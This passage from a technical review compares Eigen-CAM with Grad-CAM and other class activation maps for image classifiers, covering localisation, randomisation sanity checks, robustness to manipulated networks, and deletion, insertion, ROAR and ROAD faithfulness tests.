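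Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Eigen-CAM 0.35 and Grad-CAM++ 0.30. Cerekci and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three. This is a little surprising for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, because the test set included about 374 women with cancer, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.11 in a sample that size. The gap of 0.06 between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM could well be due to chance.

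All three scores are low, and the network's errors account for little of this. It missed 31 per cent of the cancers, but when the researchers counted only those it had found, the scores for Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM++ rose by 0.01 and Grad-CAM's did not change. The network's design may have contributed. It took two X-ray views of the same breast as two channels of a single input, like the colour channels of a photograph. A tumour usually appears at different positions in the two views, but such a network has only one grid of activations for both, so a single map would have to mark two places.

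Eigen-CAM did far better in a test on colonoscopy images. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained classifiers to detect polyps and set aside 1,000 images in which experts had outlined the polyp. They then looked at the 172 images that their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, scored at 0.90 or higher after calibration, because a doctor would be most inclined to trust the heat map in these cases. The table gives the percentage of these images in which the heat map's brightest pixel fell outside the polyp.

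| Method | Brightest pixel outside the polyp |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1 |

The gap between Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM could be due to chance, but both are far ahead of the other three methods. The standard EfficientNet-B0 averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give the same map at that layer. Their 45-point gap suggests that the maps came from an earlier layer, where averaging the gradients can misplace the highlight, or that the software for the two methods differed. Grad-CAM might fail much less often at the last layer, so this result does not show that it misses half of all polyps in general.

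Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco repeated the test with two other types of network and three training runs of each. The choice of map still mattered, but the maps did not always rank in the same order.

The earlier comparisons on photographs also gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM's boxes were better than Eigen-CAM's in the ImageNet test by Karmani and colleagues, but worse in Ornek and Ceylan's test on face masks.

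The results may differ because the target stands out more in some images than in others. A face or a polyp may be the only thing in the picture that the network has learned to represent strongly, so the first principal component mostly captures that target. ImageNet photographs and mammograms contain more competing patterns, which gives an advantage to maps that use the class. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in their thresholds, layers and software.

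### When the model is at fault

When a map misses the object, the map may have misrepresented the model, the model may have relied on something other than the object, or both. If only the second is true, the map is accurate. A localisation score cannot distinguish these cases, because it compares the map with a hand-drawn region, not with what the model used.

Choe and colleagues show that thresholding a map can fail to isolate the object even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose a patch of water makes "duck" 60 per cent likely, because most photographs of ducks include water, while a patch with a duck's feet makes it only 40 per cent likely, because the feet are usually hidden. A map of these exact probabilities will be brighter on the water than on the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that a correct threshold exists only if every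 part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

They suggest adding more photographs of ducks with visible feet, and of water without ducks, to the training data. They suspect a related problem on CUB, where every photograph shows a bird, so the network never has to learn what separates a bird from its surroundings and can rely on the few parts that distinguish one species from another. When they trained the methods on CUB with randomly chosen settings, 66 per cent of the attempts located birds less well than the centre baseline.

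The colonoscopy networks may have learned a shortcut of this kind. Of the 721 training images with polyps, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted with dyed fluid before removal. The main network recognised 98 per cent of the dyed polyps in its test set but only two of the six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a removal. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco consider this consistent with the network relying partly on the dye, though their data cannot prove it. If it does, a map that highlighted dye beside a polyp would correctly show the doctor this reliance but lose points for localisation.

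Holding either the method or the network fixed can separate their effects to some extent. In the colonoscopy test, all five maps came from the same network and the same 172 images, so the network alone cannot explain why Grad-CAM failed in 51 per cent of cases and HiResCAM in 6 per cent. In the TokenCut comparison, the method stayed the same and the best network had about three times as many correct boxes on VOC 2007 as the worst, so most of that difference must come from the networks.

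Neither comparison shows which map more accurately identifies the parts of the image its model uses. Testing that requires a network whose dependence on the image is known in advance, such as the one by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the bottom of the picture has no effect on the output. Grad-CAM's highlight on the second animal would have counted as correct localisation, since the animal was there, but it wrongly implied that the model used that part of the image.

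## Can a map that ignores the output layer explain a decision?

Eigen-CAM cannot explain why a classifier chose one class over another, because it leaves out the layers that make the choice. It can show some of the information those layers received, which sometimes helps in tracing a mistake. Muhammad and Yeasin treat this independence from the output as a strength. Their evidence is four photographs for which the network gave a wrong answer but the map still highlighted the object, though these photographs also support a much less favourable reading.

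### Two classifiers with one backbone

Let A be the backbone's activations for an image and g the classifier head, so that the class scores are g(A). An Eigen-CAM map is computed from A without using g. Two networks with the same backbone and different heads therefore produce the same map for every image, even if they always predict different classes.

Researchers often train a new classifier on a frozen backbone, as Arrighi and colleagues did. If Arrighi and colleagues had added a second classifier to one of their backbones and trained it on scrambled labels, its answers would have been useless, but the Eigen-CAM maps would have been the same. Other researchers replace a network's final layers with a support vector machine. Omae and Takahashi cite a study of cocoa beans in which this raised accuracy from 95.64 to 98.32 per cent. If the convolutional layers were unchanged, more than one answer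 in 40 changed while every Eigen-CAM map stayed the same.

The argument also applies to the classes within one network. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, describes a test that compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a randomly chosen one. A map that explains a particular class should change when the class does. Arrighi and colleagues ran a similar test, scoring the similarity between maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For networks trained in the standard way, Grad-CAM scored 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on larger photographs. They left out Eigen-CAM because it gives only one map per image, so its score would always be 1.

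The map cannot show anything that depends on g, such as which class a region favoured, whether it counted for or against the answer, or how far the score would fall without it. However, the head receives only A, so a feature missing from A cannot have influenced the decision. The map shows only one component of A, though, so a dim region may still hold strong activations that the head used.

### Two misclassified photographs

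In the first photograph, discussed earlier, VGG-16's top prediction was "dogsled" (0.543), and Eigen-CAM marked the collie (0.133). The network's third prediction was "Groenendael" (0.088), another dog breed. In the second photograph, the top predictions were "stole" (0.153), "kimono" (0.063) and "Windsor tie" (0.055), and the map marked the tie.

Muhammad and Yeasin conclude that the map is robust to errors made by the classifier head. This is fair in one respect, since the backbone did respond strongly to the dog and the tie. But the model rated "dogsled" about four times as likely as "collie", a logit difference of 1.4, and an explanation of the mistake would have to show what produced that difference. The Eigen-CAM map would have been the same even if a different head had scored "collie" higher.

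The map doesn't connect the bright region to the word "collie" either. Photographs of dogsleds usually contain dogs, so the dog may have been the evidence for "dogsled". A stole hangs around the neck, close to where a tie would be. In both cases the network may have relied on the highlighted region but given it the wrong label. Grad-CAM maps for the two competing classes, or for the difference between their logits, would help show whether it did.

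Another reason the second photograph is a weak example is that the network had hardly settled on an answer. Its top three answers together had only 27 per cent of the probability.

### Photographs altered to change the answer

Muhammad and Yeasin also altered photographs with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a very small change to the pixels that changes a classifier's label. In the two VGG-16 examples they show, both the label and the maps from Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations changed, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical.

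This result is good for finding the object, but the map missed the difference that would explain why the answer changed. A person checking the system by its heat maps would also have had no warning that someone had tampered with the image.

From these examples, Muhammad and Yeasin infer that adversarial noise affects the dense layers of the head more than the backbone, but the evidence does not support this. The network's weights are fixed, so the same backbone output always gives the same class scores, and the noise can reach the dense layers only by changing that output. The output must therefore have changed for both photographs, and the Eigen-CAM maps showed very little of the change.

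In the four-position example, halving the activation at the cat's position lowers the cat logit from 0.5 to 0.25, below the dog's 0.3, so the answer changes to "dog". The uncentred Eigen-CAM map remains (3, 3, 0, 0), even though the whole change took place in the backbone.

The mathematics also predicts steady maps. A small change to A rotates the first component by an angle roughly equal to the size of the change divided by the gap between the first two singular values. If one pattern dominates the image, the gap is wide and the map barely changes, whichever layers amplify the noise.

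A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The noise might change A by a small fraction and then grow in the dense layers. Testing this would require measuring the relative change, ‖A′ − A‖/‖A‖, after every layer for many images. The changes in the Grad-CAM maps cannot replace this measurement. If Muhammad and Yeasin computed each map for the predicted class, a new label meant a map for a different class. When Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM still located both animals in maps computed for their own classes.

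### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of a trained network should look different from one made after its weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They re-initialised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps at each stage. They also randomised single layers separately. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set.

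"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures that look much like some heat maps. When the weights of Inception v3 were randomised in 17 stages, maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave nearly the same picture throughout. Grad-CAM's result is less clear, because on one of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

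The study predates Eigen-CAM by two years, but part of how Eigen-CAM would do on its test can be worked out without an experiment. Randomising VGG-16's three dense layers replaces about 90 per cent of its weights and reduces the network to guessing, but it doesn't change the Eigen-CAM map, which is computed without those layers.

Randomising the convolutional layers can change an Eigen-CAM map, but there seem to be no published measurements of this. The nearest evidence comes from other methods. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which introduces a high-resolution class activation map, randomised VGG-16 from the top down. The maps quickly lost their connection to the class after the first classifier layer was randomised, then lost more and more image features as the randomisation moved down. Wang and colleagues found that maps from Score-CAM, which like Eigen-CAM uses no gradients, changed on a completely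 untrained network. Both methods depend on the class score, so their maps can change for reasons that do not apply to Eigen-CAM.

Randomising only the last convolutional layer might change an Eigen-CAM map only partly, leaving it on the same object, especially against a plain background. If a filter's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², and x is the list of inputs under the filter, then the average squared activation after the ReLU is s²‖x‖²/2. Across many random filters, positions with strong inputs therefore keep strong outputs.

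In a related analysis of architecture, Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of map behaved like edge detectors in a network with one random convolutional layer. An untrained network can therefore produce a picture with recognisable shapes.

### What remains of the test after its critics

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the results of sanity checks. For example, if each image has only one object on an empty background, a trained network and one with random weights may give similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight. Their modified test uses images that combine several objects or parts of objects. Guided backpropagation passes this test, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

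Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe a separate fault in the similarity score, SSIM, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM depends partly on the covariance between two maps, which is near zero for unrelated patterns of noise, so a method that returns pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues compared this test with one that blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image and tracked the class score. Guided backpropagation did worse than input gradients on the randomisation test but clearly better on the blurring test.

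A faithful map can also stay similar after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, because skip connections carry activations around the layer, so a faithful map of that network should change very little. The choice of layer can matter a lot for other methods too. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), shuffling one layer by itself left maps that correlated at 0.92 with the originals, while shuffling any of three other layers lowered the correlation to about 0.1.

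Binder and colleagues also prove a theorem that gives Eigen-CAM some support. It applies when a layer with random weights separately adds up the contributions from two equally large groups of activations, one at least K times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most 1/2 − arctan(K)/π, or about 6 per cent for K = 5. For someone who knew nothing about the head, strong activations would therefore be a reasonable guide to where its output came from.

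However, a trained head is not random, and training can give a strong channel almost no weight or make several strong channels cancel out. The theorem also doesn't show which class the strong activations favour.

Other researchers have tried to repair the test while keeping its principle. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions. One uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation, instead of using similarity scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists the original test as a measure of fidelity.

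These criticisms are mainly about how to interpret partial similarity. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect, but object to using it to rank methods that pass. Eigen-CAM's map, by contrast, stays exactly the same when the head is randomised, whatever the image, task or similarity measure, because its formula does not use the head.

Whether ignoring the output layer disqualifies Eigen-CAM depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues would reject a method if it ignores information that the task requires. By that standard, Eigen-CAM is unsuitable for debugging a classifier head but could still be suitable for inspecting a backbone.

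### Networks trained to mislead their heat maps

Ignoring the output layer can also protect a map from manipulation. Suppose someone adds the same list of weights, u, to every class in that layer. For any given image, all the logits change by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But Grad-CAM's channel weights now include u, so its map can highlight something that has no effect on the choice of class. Eigen-CAM's map correctly stays the same.

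Piland and colleagues designed DiffGradCAM, which subtracts other logits, to cancel u. To test it, they fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one epoch with an extra objective that pushed the heat map towards the edges of the image. This was meant to make the networks' explanations misleading while keeping their predictions. The Eigen-CAM maps changed too, so the fine-tuning must have altered the backbones as well as the heads.

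The table gives the average squared difference between each map before and after fine-tuning, for 5,000 photographs. Lower values mean the map changed less. The "mean" versions of DiffGradCAM subtract the average of the other logits.

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| Score-CAM | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
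| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Eigen-CAM changed less than Grad-CAM on three networks, but on ConvNeXt it changed more than any of the other 11 maps in the study. Grad-CAM++ changed less than Eigen-CAM on all four networks, so a map can use gradients and still be stable. The sign of an Eigen-CAM map is arbitrary, which may partly explain the ConvNeXt result. ConvNeXt's blocks do not end in a ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and fine-tuning could have reversed a map without changing the underlying pattern much.

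Small differences between scores in the table mean little, since Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet, yet their scores differ by 0.015. The measure also favours compact maps, because two maps that are dark almost everywhere cannot differ by much. Eigen-CAM's maps were more compact than Grad-CAM's for the standard networks Arrighi and colleagues tested.

Piland and colleagues also tested DenseNets that sort iris images into seven types, such as real, printed and diseased. Networks trained to direct their maps to the edges were 97.7 per cent accurate, compared with 97.2 per cent for networks trained with regions that people had marked as useful. In the published example, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges as intended. Eigen-CAM did not, but it also highlighted different features from DiffGradCAM.

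The scoring assumes that a map should stay the same if the predictions do. But two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. If fine-tuning made a network rely more on the edges of the image, a faithful map should have shifted towards them. Pixel-removal tests might have revealed such a change, but Piland and colleagues considered them unsuitable for measuring vulnerability to manipulation. A low score therefore shows that a map is hard to manipulate, but not that it is faithful, since an edge detector, which ignores the network, would get a perfect score of zero.

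### The case for examining the backbone alone

The best defence of Eigen-CAM is that the backbone and head of an ordinary classifier are trained together to reduce classification errors. The backbone's features exist because they helped with some classification decisions, so it is reasonable to ask where they are strong.

This defence is weaker when someone adds the head later, as with the frozen backbones of Arrighi and colleagues or the DINO models, because the backbone did not learn its features for that classifier. Even in an ordinary ImageNet network, the backbone learns features for 1,000 classes, so the strongest pattern in a photograph may be useful for many of them but irrelevant to the choice between the two competing classes.

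Muhammad and Yeasin point out that a network can learn the right features and still misclassify an image, or classify it correctly with the wrong features. A class-agnostic map can help locate the source of an error. Suppose a network labels a collie as a dogsled. If the map covers the snow but not the dog, the backbone may respond too weakly to dogs, and training on more varied photographs of dogs might improve it. If the map covers the dog, the head becomes a more likely source of the error. A Grad-CAM map for "dogsled" is harder to use this way because it combines the backbone's activations with the head's weights.

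The diagnosis is only tentative, because a bright region on the dog does not show that the features there can tell a collie from a Groenendael. Wang and colleagues observed that Score-CAM could locate objects well even in a network that classified badly. A dark region on the dog isn't conclusive either, since the dog may appear in the second component.

Training a new linear classifier on the frozen activations gives a firmer answer. If it does well on new images of the kind that the original network got wrong, the features contained the necessary information and the original head did not use it. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier that Arrighi and colleagues trained reached 94.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained as a whole.

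That experiment measures the features over a whole dataset and takes far longer than making a heat map. Eigen-CAM is more useful earlier, for choosing which individual mistakes to investigate.

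## What happens when the highlighted pixels are removed?

If a model relied on the pixels that a map ranks highest, removing them should lower its score for the class. On photographs with one main object, Eigen-CAM does almost as well as Grad-CAM in this test, although it doesn't use the class to make its map. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, it did worse than a random map would on average when the class tested was the cat. All these results need careful interpretation, because the model's score can change because the altered image looks strange, as well as because evidence is missing.

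| Test | Removes | Fills the gap with | Measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, pixel flipping | Highest-ranked pixels, step by step | Black, grey or a blurred copy | Average class score over all steps | Lower |
| Insertion | Everything, then restores the highest-ranked pixels first | Black, grey or a blurred copy | Average class score over all steps | Higher |
| Average drop | Dim areas of the map, in proportion to their dimness | Darkness | Percentage fall in the class score | Lower |
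| ROAR | Highest-ranked pixels in every image of the dataset | A fixed value | Accuracy of a newly trained network | Lower |
| ROAD | Highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels | A noisy average of neighbouring pixels | Class score or accuracy of the original network | Lower for highest-ranked, higher for lowest-ranked |

### Deletion and insertion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the image after k removals, and the deletion score, as:

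- Iₖ = I ⊙ (1 − Mₖ) + I₀ ⊙ Mₖ
- deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(Iₖ)

The deletion test replaces the k highest-ranked pixels of the original image I with the corresponding pixels of a replacement image I₀, such as a black image. The mask Mₖ is 1 at those k pixels and 0 elsewhere, N is the number of pixels, and f is the model's probability for the class. Insertion swaps I and I₀, so it starts from the replacement image and restores the original pixels. Pixel flipping is almost the same test as deletion.

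The four-position example shows what the scores measure. The image has a dog at the first two positions, a cat at the third and nothing at the fourth, and the cat logit is 0.5. Zeroing a position's activations stands in for removing its pixels, and the logit stands in for the probability. Grad-CAM's map for "cat" ranks the cat position first. Eigen-CAM's map, (3, 3, 0, 0), ranks both dog positions first and ties the cat position with the empty one.

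| Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eigen-CAM, cat third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Eigen-CAM, cat last | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Average of all possible orders | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.19 |

Eigen-CAM does worse than a random order here because the dog positions have no effect on the cat logit. The insertion scores give the same ranking, with 0.5 for Grad-CAM, 0.31 for a random order and at most 0.25 for Eigen-CAM. For the dog logit, Grad-CAM would rank the positions exactly as Eigen-CAM does, so the two would tie.

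Deletion and insertion can give different results when a picture contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose a photograph shows two cats and either is enough for a confident answer. Removing one barely changes the model's confidence, so a map must rank both cats highly to do well on deletion. On insertion, confidence recovers as soon as one cat is back, so the other cat's rank matters little.

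### Average drop

Average drop uses the map's values as well as their ranking of the pixels. The software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so a pixel with a map value of 0.3 keeps 30 per cent of its brightness. The score is the percentage by which the model's confidence falls, averaged over many images. A companion measure counts the images for which confidence rises.

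A map that equals 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect average drop of zero, although it contains no information. Researchers therefore also need to report the size of the highlighted area.

Which method looks better can depend on whether a test uses only the ranking of pixels or also their brightness in the map. Schinagl and colleagues compared methods for explaining ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. One method, MDA, searches for the order of patches that does best on deletion and insertion for each image. It scored better than ViT-CX on both tests, with 0.156 against 0.175 on deletion and 0.611 against 0.571 on insertion. But it did worse on average drop, with 48.7 per cent against 12.5. MDA's maps may have ranked the patches well but given too many useful ones low values. Taking the square root of every value in a map would brighten its dim parts and change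 its average drop without changing its deletion or insertion scores.

### When the altered image looks like nothing in the training data

A photograph with a large black patch is unlike the images most classifiers are trained on. The class score may fall because the patch hides evidence or because the network responds unpredictably to the patch itself. If the unpredictable response is strong enough, every map gets a similar result on the removal test.

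Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found this in a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They repeated the deletion test with four kinds of replacement. One used black patches and another used white, both with values outside the range of the test scans. A third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes a patch from the transformer's attention calculations instead of painting over it. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

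| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When pixels were removed by covering them with black patches, no method did much better than removing them in random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking instead, all three methods did clearly better than random. A user who ran only the black-patch test could have concluded that the maps were worthless.

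Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed pixels. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM do change places, but their scores never differ by more than 0.01, and their confidence intervals overlap in every column of the results table. The replacement had a much larger effect on whether the test could separate a good map from a random one. The study used a single network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

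Attention masking is a good solution for transformers, but a convolutional network such as VGG-16 needs a value at every pixel. Arrighi and colleagues describe another approach, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model with data augmentation to make its predictions on altered images more reliable. But fine-tuning changes the model, so a map that scores well on the fine-tuned version may not be equally faithful to the original. Users also can't always fine-tune the model they want to explain.

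### Retraining, and information in the shape of the hole

ROAR (remove and retrain) makes a map for every image in a dataset, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each image, and trains a new network on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which proposes a variant of the test, explains that a steeper fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a better map. According to Poolpol and colleagues, the original ROAR study found that several methods did hardly better than random rankings.

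However, the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose the original recognises cats by their ears, and a faithful map marks the ears in every photograph. If the ears are removed, a new network can learn to use tails instead, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, which may not show what the original model used. Arrighi and colleagues decided against ROAR partly because it requires retraining and measures a model's performance instead of its individual predictions.

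The shape of the removed area can also reveal an image's class. If a map outlines each animal exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole in one photograph and a bird-shaped hole in another. A retrained network can learn to classify the holes, which makes a precise map look worse than a vague one. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage of class information strongly affects the results of removal tests. It helps explain why different versions of the tests rank the same methods differently.

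Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), is meant to make the removal hard to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some random noise. It doesn't require retraining the network, so it uses up to 99 per cent less computation than tests that do. They also report that different versions of the test agree more often when they use ROAD.

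ROAD reduces the influence of the removed region's shape but doesn't eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested the effect of blurring a finished map or replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Yet both improved the average ROAD score in most comparisons. Smooth maps may therefore have an unfair advantage over maps made pixel by pixel. This matters less for comparing Grad-CAM with Eigen-CAM at the same layer, because both start from the same coarse grid and the software enlarges both in the same way.

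### Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM on the same networks

Arrighi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, which has 50 classes and outlines of the objects. They trained each network with three objectives, using five random seeds for each:

- Cross-entropy is the standard objective for classifiers and raises the probability of the correct class.
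- Supervised contrastive training pulls the network's outputs for images of one class together and pushes those for other classes away.
- Triplet training does something similar with three images at a time, two from the same class and one from another.

The contrastive and triplet objectives need an added linear classifier. On ImageNet-S50, accuracy was 89.2 per cent with cross-entropy, 85.9 per cent with contrastive training and 82.6 per cent with triplet training. The maps came from the last convolutional block, and the Grad-CAM maps were for the predicted class.

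| Measure | Cross-entropy, Grad-CAM | Cross-entropy, Eigen-CAM | Contrastive, Grad-CAM | Contrastive, Eigen-CAM | Triplet, Grad-CAM | Triplet, Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pixel flipping, ImageNet-S50 (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Stability under noise, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
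| Stability under noise, ImageNet-S50 (higher is better) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Brightest pixel on the object, ImageNet-S50 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Share of the map on the object, ImageNet-S50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

With cross-entropy, Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM differ by only 0.01 on pixel flipping, no more than the spread between training runs. With the other two objectives, Grad-CAM has a small but more convincing lead on ImageNet-S50. Maps with the wrong sign could account for some of Eigen-CAM's deficit. Arrighi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does better overall, although Eigen-CAM's maps were mostly steadier.

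The table has no score for a random order, so it doesn't show how much better than chance either method is. The paper's printed formula for pixel flipping measures the fall in the class score, so higher would be better, but its text and table treat lower scores as better, as in the deletion test.

The training objective made more difference than the choice of map. Contrastive training lowered Grad-CAM's pixel-flipping score from 0.37 to 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.17 to 0.10 on ImageNet-S50. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the maps became more faithful, because a network that starts at 60 per cent confidence scores a third lower than one that starts at 90, even if both lose confidence at the same relative rate. Arrighi and colleagues suggest another reason: contrastive networks may cope better with altered images, so the test works more reliably on them.

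They also consider the pointing results too noisy to interpret, because the reported standard deviation is about 0.4. But scoring each image as 0 or 1 produces a large spread between images. For a hit rate of 0.84, the standard deviation is √(0.84 × 0.16), or 0.37, the figure in the paper. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller if the test set is large, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 with triplet training is probably real. The 0.01 gap between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM with cross-entropy training could easily be chance.

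### One object or two

The scores are close because photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-S50 mostly show one main object, which the network usually classifies correctly. In such photographs, the strongest pattern and the evidence for the predicted class tend to be in the same place. For example, if the four-position image contained only the dog, its rows would be (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM for "dog" would both rank the two dog positions first, so every removal test that depends on ranking would score them equally.

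The breast MRI study gives a rough measure of how much class information helps. Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of several gradient methods by averaging the maps for the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, while HiResCAM hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Attention Rollout, which ignores the class by design, scored 0.413. A class-agnostic map can therefore be much better than random and still miss evidence that the best class-specific maps highlight. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which mix evidence for a class with evidence against it, so the loss of class information is not the only reason they did worse. The study did not include Eigen-CAM.

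Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCAM*, tested Eigen-CAM on a photograph of a dog and a cat. They compared 11 methods, using a DenseNet-161 and asking about the cat. Their version of ROAD combines two removals:

ROAD = (C_low − C_high) / 2

C_low is the model's confidence after ROAD replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, and C_high is its confidence after ROAD replaces the highest-ranked ones. The score measures how far C_low exceeds C_high, averaged over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image. A higher score is better, and a random map should score about zero because its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels matter equally on average.

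The 11 methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. Eigen-CAM's score was negative. Its map marked the dog, so removing its highest-ranked pixels lowered the cat score less than removing its lowest-ranked ones, as in the four-position example. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that Eigen-CAM works well on pictures with a single subject, but that in other pictures a user must choose which component to show. They also report low or negative scores for it in other tests. They used pytorch-grad-cam, so an arbitrary sign may have contributed here too.

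Their own method, MetaCAM, adds up several maps and keeps only the pixels with the highest totals. Surprisingly, adding Eigen-CAM raised its score on the same photograph from 0.295 to 0.393, while adding a map of random noise instead raised it only to 0.314. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a bad map makes the method keep fewer pixels, on which the other maps agree most strongly. The share of pixels it kept did fall from 19 to 10 per cent. However, they chose that share to get the highest ROAD score on the same photograph, so some of the gain may come from this tuning.

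A single photograph is weak evidence, but the limitation follows from the method itself. Suppose a test based on the idea behind grid pointing puts photographs of four different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, produces a map for each class in turn, and measures the share of the map's brightness that falls in the correct quarter. Eigen-CAM gives the same map all four times, so its four shares add up to 100 per cent and average exactly 25 per cent, which is chance. Improving the decomposition cannot raise that average as long as the map ignores the class.

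Class-specific maps can score higher on the grid, but a high score doesn't prove they are faithful either. Grids are also unlike the network's training images, and one cell of a feature map can include information from neighbouring photographs.

Synthetic scenes allow a stricter test. A researcher can draw scenes with two objects, train a network on labels that depend on only one of them, and then redraw a scene without each object in turn. The training data can also include scenes with one object missing, so that the altered scenes resemble ones the network was trained on. The change in the class score then shows how much each object mattered, and the researcher can compare the map with that result. The researcher needs to measure this change, not infer it from the labelling rule, because the network may have learned something other than that rule.

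### When removal tests and object masks disagree

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, overlap with object masks and the deletion test rank Score-CAM and the paper's new method in opposite order. Score-CAM had the best overlap on bird photographs, at 0.576, compared with 0.319 for the new method. On the deletion test, where lower is better, Score-CAM scored 0.426 and the new method 0.164.

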